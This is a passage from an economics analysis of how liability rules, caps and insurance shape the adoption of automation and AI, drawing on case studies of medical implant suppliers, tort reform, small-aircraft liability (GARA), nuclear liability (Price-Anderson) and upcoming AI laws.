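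As with the liability rules, the disclaimer and cap give the hotels a reason to supervise the agent, while full cover gives the developer a reason to improve it. An owner that built and ran its own system would have both incentives. Digital Diagnostics came close to having both when it accepted liability for its eye test, because the clinics could do little to change the system's decisions.

### Can insurers make deployers more careful?

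An insured company has less reason to prevent losses, but its insurer has a reason to make the company prevent them. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurance reduces harm when the insurer's efforts outweigh the customer's carelessness. Insurers can charge safer customers less, monitor them, require precautions and refuse claims from customers who break the rules. They can also pay for safety research or lobby for stricter laws.

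Insurance could help when companies can't pay for the damage they do. The property company in the earlier example had only $20,000 and didn't check its AI's decisions to delay wall repairs. Suppose the law required it to insure the full $40,000 of damage that each fallen wall does to a neighbour's property. Without checks, 30 walls in 1,000 would fall, so a premium that just covered the damage would be $1.2 million for all 1,000 walls. With checks, six would fall and the premium would be $240,000.

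If the company checked, it would save $960,000 in premiums and avoid $48,000 in lost business, but it would give up $800,000 by repairing 80 more walls and spend $132,000 on the checks. It would check, because it would be $76,000 better off. But if the insurer couldn't tell whether the company was checking, the premium would be the same either way and the company wouldn't check.

Trout expects insurers to help most with catastrophic accidents that harm people other than a product's buyers, because the market does little to discourage such accidents and companies tend to underestimate them. Insurers would help much less with small risks and harm to customers, since companies already lose business over those. Trout proposes requiring the largest AI developers to insure against catastrophes through a specialized insurer, ideally one they own together. An insurer owned by a single developer wouldn't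 meet the requirement, because the risk would stay inside the company.

Trout doesn't expect this arrangement to emerge without government intervention, so the proposal is little evidence of what AI insurers are doing now. Trout also works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in the idea but didn't fund the research. Critics cited in the article point out that insurers have sometimes underpriced risks to win customers, or encouraged customers to tick boxes and hide information. For example, an insurer might demand proof that an employee approved each of an agent's actions, even if the employee never read them.

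The start-up Harbor plans to combine insurance with control by monitoring a company's agents, blocking bad actions and putting its own money behind the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). Blocking actions as they happen is more promising than an annual questionnaire, because agents can do a lot of damage in seconds. But Harbor had only just raised $10 million in October 2026, so customers would need to know who would pay if many agents failed at once.

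### Does insurance speed up safe deployments or risky ones?

If premiums match each customer's risk, a deployer still pays for its losses on average but avoids the risk of a single ruinous bill. A small company could then deploy a safe system that only larger ones could otherwise risk deploying. If everyone pays the same premium, safe deployers subsidize dangerous ones, and insurance becomes another way to pass losses on to others. Insurers in 2026 have few claims to learn from, so they are likely to charge some customers far too much and others far too little.

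Even accurately priced insurance favours AI uses whose victims seldom recover their losses, such as chatbots that mislead customers, because the premium reflects only the claims that victims win. Making the operator liable for more of the harm would raise the premium, but buying more insurance wouldn't.

Insurance also doesn't let a deployer rearrange the site or give orders to everyone there, as a mining company can. It may make permission easier to get, since a regulator can require proof that victims will be paid, but it gives the neighbours no share of the savings.

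Insurers may even prefer single owners. In a mine closed to the public, trucks repeat the same trips, records are good and the damage from one accident is limited, so the mine is easier to insure than an agent that deals with thousands of strangers. A large mining company may not need the cover, but a small quarry might, if an insurer's promise to replace a wrecked truck persuaded its bank to finance the fleet.

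## Does adoption change when the law moves the losses?

A mining company that bears most of the losses on its site can also clear the roads and keep strangers out, so it is hard to tell whether its trucks went driverless early because it bears the losses or because the site made automation easier. A change in the law can move losses from one party to another while the machines stay the same. If adoption then speeds up or slows down, technical ease is unlikely to be the reason.

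Other things that affect adoption may change at the same time as the law, so researchers need a comparison group. Suppose one state makes operators pay for every injury their delivery robots cause. Over two years, the number of robots there grows from 1,000 to 1,200, while in similar states without the law it grows from 1,000 to 1,500. The comparison suggests that the law kept 300 robots off the streets, even though the number in the first state grew.

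This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that the two groups would otherwise have grown at the same rate. It exaggerates the effect if operators moved robots across the state line, because that lowers one count and raises the other. It also misleads if crashes had frightened customers before the state passed the law. A change that seems to affect only who pays may also affect something else. In the American mortgage market, the credit score at which lenders could supposedly pass losses to investors was also the score at which they let software decide on loans.

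### When suppliers of implant materials became targets

In the 1980s, Vitek was the leading American maker of implants that replace the jaw joint. Surgeons later noticed that the implants were breaking up and that patients were losing bone, and Vitek filed for bankruptcy in June 1990. Patients then sued DuPont, a large chemical company that had supplied five cents' worth of polymer for each implant. Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, count 651 lawsuits involving 1,605 patients and spouses. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but its defense took ten years and cost over $40 million.

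At about the same time, patients with silicone breast implants were suing silicone suppliers, and other suppliers decided that implants weren't worth the risk. DuPont, Dow Chemical and Dow Corning stopped selling materials for permanent implants. In an industry survey, about 60% of suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits. Many of the others would sell only to customers who promised to cover their legal losses and could prove they had the money.

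Galasso and Luo use a simple model to explain why a supplier might leave the market instead of raising its price. In a version with dollar amounts, implant makers would pay anything from $0 to $100 for a batch of material, with equal numbers at every price, and the material costs nothing to produce. If the supplier charges *p* and expects each batch to cost it *l* in lawsuits, its profit per potential customer is

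*(p − l) × (1 − p/100)*

The best price is halfway between *l* and $100.

| Expected lawsuit cost per batch | Best price | Share of makers that buy | Profit per potential customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $50 | 50% | $25 |
| $20 | $60 | 40% | $16 |
| $60 | $80 | 20% | $4 |
| $100 or more | None | 0% | $0 |

DuPont was far beyond the last row, because it had earned only a few thousand dollars in total from jaw implants. Its expected cost also included managers' time and uncertainty about what the next jury would do.

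Galasso and Luo measured the effect on new technology by sorting 46,645 American medical device patents into narrow technical categories. They left out jaw and breast implants, whose own failures could have discouraged inventors. For the years 1985 to 1995, they then compared categories in which at least 80% of patents were for implants against all other categories.

Patenting followed similar trends in implants and other devices until 1990. After that, the average implant category had about 0.98 patents a year, 36% fewer than the 1.54 expected from the trend in other devices. The gap widened as more suppliers left the market.

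Implant patents by American firms fell significantly compared with those by foreign firms that sold in the United States. The foreign firms faced the same patients and courts but could more easily buy materials abroad, so patients growing wary of all implants, or implant makers growing more afraid of being sued themselves, wouldn't explain the difference. The fall was only slightly smaller when firms that worked on both implants and other devices were left out, which suggests that firms didn't just switch to inventing other devices. DuPont's own polymer research didn't suffer noticeably, since implants were a tiny part of its market.

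Congress passed the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act in 1998. It protects a supplier from lawsuits over an implant if the supplier had no part in designing, testing or producing the implant and the material wasn't defective. Four or five years later, implant patenting had returned to its earlier level relative to other devices. The recovery is weaker evidence than the fall, because implant makers had also found substitute materials and offered suppliers better protection. Patenting didn't rise above its earlier relative level, so the missing inventions were probably lost rather than postponed.

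DuPont's withdrawal fits the idea that the same party needs to have both the gains and the losses, because the company faced huge losses on a product that earned it almost nothing. But the 1998 law didn't give both to one party. Implant makers remained liable, and if a maker went bankrupt, its patients could no longer seek compensation from the supplier. The recovery therefore fits the loss-shedding view at least as well. Galasso and Luo estimate that the missing devices cost society at least $4.1 billion a year, but they don't fully subtract the harm that some of those devices would have done.

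### When doctors had less to lose

Many American states have capped the damages that patients can win for pain and suffering. Galasso and Luo (2016), in *Tort Reform and Innovation*, found that patenting of medical instruments was about 14% lower in states with a cap, based on data from 1985 to 2005. The fall came mostly after five years and was largest in fields where patients sue most often, such as surgery and orthopaedics. Patenting of measuring instruments with no medical use showed no such fall. These results suggest that limiting liability does not always encourage new technology.

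Their explanation is that doctors buy some devices to avoid being sued. Suppose a monitor costs $150 more than it is worth to the patient but lowers the chance of a claim by half a percentage point. If a claim costs the doctor $50,000 in money, time and reputation, the monitor saves the doctor $250 on average, so the doctor buys it. If a cap reduces the cost of a claim to $20,000, the average saving falls to $100, which is too little to justify the extra $150.

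A cap has the opposite effect on a risky treatment. If a treatment is worth an extra $500 to the patient but raises the chance of a claim by two percentage points, it costs the doctor $1,000 in expected claims before the cap and $400 after, so the cap makes the doctor willing to use it. For medical instruments, the lost demand for protective devices seems to have outweighed the new demand for risky ones.

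Liability could affect AI in medicine in the same way. Doctors with a lot to lose might buy software that catches their mistakes and avoid software that treats patients without a doctor. Lower liability would then favour autonomous software, even if it reduced total spending on medical AI.

### Inventing a device and putting it to use

Patents measure invention, but the claim is about deployment. In their implant study, Galasso and Luo also examined applications to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell high-risk devices, a step much closer to deployment than patenting. In their preferred estimate, these applications fell by about half for implants relative to other devices. The estimate is too imprecise to show that applications fell more than patents did.

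Hospitals kept using existing implants. Across 32 types of hospital procedure from 1987 to 1995, those that involved implants didn't become significantly less common relative to the rest. Some makers had stockpiled the materials they needed for their current products. The procedure data are coarse, but they suggest that the lawsuits mainly held back new devices.

Liability can also reduce deployment without affecting patenting. In *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, Galasso and Luo (2026) studied lawsuits against leading medical device firms. They found that firms, including those that hadn't been sued, introduced fewer new products in a device category after lawsuits in it. The firms' patenting didn't slow down, so a study that counted only patents would have missed the effect.

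Doctors can also change how they use existing technology as soon as the law changes. Galasso and Luo cite research by Avraham and Schanzenbach on heart attack patients in states that capped damages. The chance that a patient would have either bypass surgery or an angioplasty, which widens an artery, fell by 1.25 to 2 percentage points. Angioplasties became less common, while bypasses, which are more invasive and pay better, became slightly more common.

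### Ending liability for old aircraft

Small aircraft provide evidence on both production and use. Until 1994, someone hurt in a crash could sue an American manufacturer over any plane it had ever built. Rodriguez (2005) recounts in *Tort Reform & GARA* that Cessna stopped making piston-engine planes in 1986 but spent almost $25 million a year on lawsuits over the next eight years, including one about a 47-year-old plane. Its competitor Beech studied 203 crashes and found that none resulted from a design or manufacturing defect, but it still spent an average of $530,000 defending each claim.

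The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 generally ended manufacturers' liability for a plane once it was 18 years old. It applies to aircraft with fewer than 20 seats that aren't on scheduled passenger flights. When a part is replaced, a new 18-year period starts for that part.

American manufacturers shipped 18,000 small aircraft in 1978, 928 in 1994 and 2,816 in 2000, according to GAO's *General Aviation* (2001). Cessna started making piston planes again in 1996 and accounted for much of the increase. One large manufacturer told GAO that it was defending about 80 lawsuits, down from around 900 in the early 1980s.

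There is no good comparison group for these figures. The economy was booming in the late 1990s, and more companies were buying shares in business jets. In 1994, NASA and the aviation regulator had also started a programme to develop new technology for small planes. The six experts GAO consulted still rated the Act the most important reason for the recovery in manufacturing. But Congress acted when sales were at their lowest, so some recovery was likely anyway. Shipments in 2000 were only 16% of the 1978 figure.

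Liability may not explain the original collapse either. AIN's *Remembering GARA* (2024) reports that deliveries had already dropped from nearly 18,000 in 1979 to about 2,500 six years later, a period that included two recessions. Lawsuits over old planes also drained Cessna's funds, but they would have cost about the same whether or not it closed its production line. For a new plane, the Act removes only the liability that would arise after 18 years, which may matter little to a company deciding what to build today.

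The effect on accidents is easier to isolate because a manufacturer can't redesign a plane when it turns 18, but the owner then loses the right to sue over its original parts. *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2008) compares older planes with younger ones, before and after the Act, using records on 20,000 planes from 1982 to 2003. Losing the right to sue reduced a plane's annual chance of an accident by about 11%, from a base of 0.74%.

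They got almost the same result by following planes that turned 18 after the Act passed. When they pretended that Congress had passed it in 1987, they found no fall. Comparing only 17- and 19-year-old planes gave a fall of about 15%, but it wasn't statistically significant. In the version they published in 2012, the fall was 13.6%, according to Tabarrok's Marginal Revolution blog post *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013).

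Owners seem to have flown less and taken more care. The share of planes in active use fell by about 5%, and night flying fell by about two thirds from an already low level. Pilots also wore seat belts and filed flight plans more often.

These owners came closer to being the single party in the claim, since they enjoyed the flight and bore more of the cost of a crash, but they used their planes less. Manufacturers, who bore less of the losses than before, built more. Both responses fit the simple rule that a party does less of something when it has to pay for more of the harm. The owners' response is stronger evidence because it comes with a comparison group.

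Making manufacturers pay for accidents can also make flying more dangerous if it delays the replacement of old planes. Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, found that liability costs had pushed up the price of new planes, so people kept flying old ones. They estimate that the ageing fleet raised the accident rate by 25% to 35% between 1981 and 2000. If driverless cars are safer than human drivers, a liability rule that makes them too expensive could have a similar effect.

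### Limiting liability for nuclear accidents

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limited what the American nuclear industry would have to pay for an accident. Each reactor's owner buys a fixed amount of private insurance. If the damage is greater, every owner contributes up to $165.9 million per reactor, with payments limited to $24.7 million per reactor per year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). The insurance and these contributions total about $16.1 billion. In a $100 billion accident, the victims would depend on Congress for the remaining $83.9 billion, and the Act doesn't specify where that money would come from.

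Congress meant the Act to protect a new industry for ten years but has kept renewing it. In *Regulation* (2002), a Cato Institute magazine, the economist Anthony Heyes quotes Vice President Dick Cheney as warning that "nobody's going to invest in nuclear power plants" without it. The Act may have made private reactors possible, but it is hard to know how many companies would have built them with full liability, because the commercial industry in the United States grew up under the Act and countries such as Canada limited liability too.

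One way to judge its importance is to estimate how much owners would have to pay for full insurance. Heyes discusses Dubin and Rothwell's 1990 estimate and a correction he and Liston-Heyes published in 1998. The Congressional Budget Office's *Results and Implications of the Analysis* gives a third figure.

| Estimate | Subsidy per reactor per year | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Dubin and Rothwell | Up to $33 million | Extrapolates from the price of insurance against smaller losses |
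| Heyes and Liston-Heyes | About a tenth of that | The same method, with an error corrected |
| Congressional Budget Office | About $600,000 | Multiplies the chance of an accident by the damage |

Heyes does not trust the first two estimates, one of which is his own, because both assume that insurers know the true risk of a catastrophe, and he thinks nobody does. The third estimate describes a $500 billion accident that happens three times in 100 million years, which works out at only $15,000 a year. Unless the published figures contain an error, smaller and more frequent accidents would have to account for the rest of the estimate. Even if the true cost were $6 million a year, full insurance would add only about 1% to the cost of power from a new reactor.

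Rothwell later concluded that there had been no direct subsidy, as the pro-nuclear blog Atomic Insights points out in *Quantifying the Price-Anderson "subsidy"*. Heyes answers this kind of argument by saying that if the government paid for his car insurance, he would be better off whether or not he crashed. An average cost may also understate how much the limit matters to investors, who could fear a single ruinous bill even if it is very unlikely. But bankruptcy already limits how much a company can lose.

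The liability limit's effect on safety is disputed because it weakens one reason to be careful but leaves others in place. An owner whose reactor melts down still loses the reactor and the owner's reputation, and regulators can insist on precautions. Heyes doubts that regulators can fully replace liability. In a Canadian court case about a similar limit, an economist testified that an internal memo showed the power company Ontario Hydro using its own discretion on safety and looking for cheaper alternatives. That shows that cost influenced decisions, but it doesn't show that the limit caused any accident. Heyes found little or no hard evidence on whether the limit affects safety.

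Because the owners share the cost of accidents equally, a careful owner has to help pay for a careless one's accident. But this also gives each owner a reason to press the others to be careful.

### Coming tests with AI

The EU's new product liability rules, Colorado's AI law and Britain's system for self-driving vehicles are all due to take full effect by the end of 2027, so it is too early to measure how any of them affects adoption.

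Colorado could provide the most useful comparison. Researchers could measure the share of employers that let software reject job applicants without human review, in Colorado and in similar states, before and after Colorado's law takes effect. If the share fell only in Colorado, that would support the loss-shedding view. If it didn't fall, the result would be harder to interpret, because employers might expect a court or the federal government to block the law. Europe will be harder to study because the EU AI Act is changing other rules at the same time, and developers often sell the same product in every member state.

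The implant lawsuits also suggest how AI developers might respond to greater liability. Galasso and Luo expect suppliers to withdraw from markets where harms are hard to predict and many customers are small firms that could go bankrupt. They name AI and robotics as likely examples. A start-up that builds a medical product on another company's AI model might be unable to compensate an injured patient, who would then have a reason to sue the model's developer. If the developer expected to lose more in court than it earned from medicine, it could ban medical uses and keep selling to everyone else. But a developer can charge a hospital far more than the five cents DuPont earned from each implant, and it can monitor how customers use its model, so it has more reason to stay than DuPont did.
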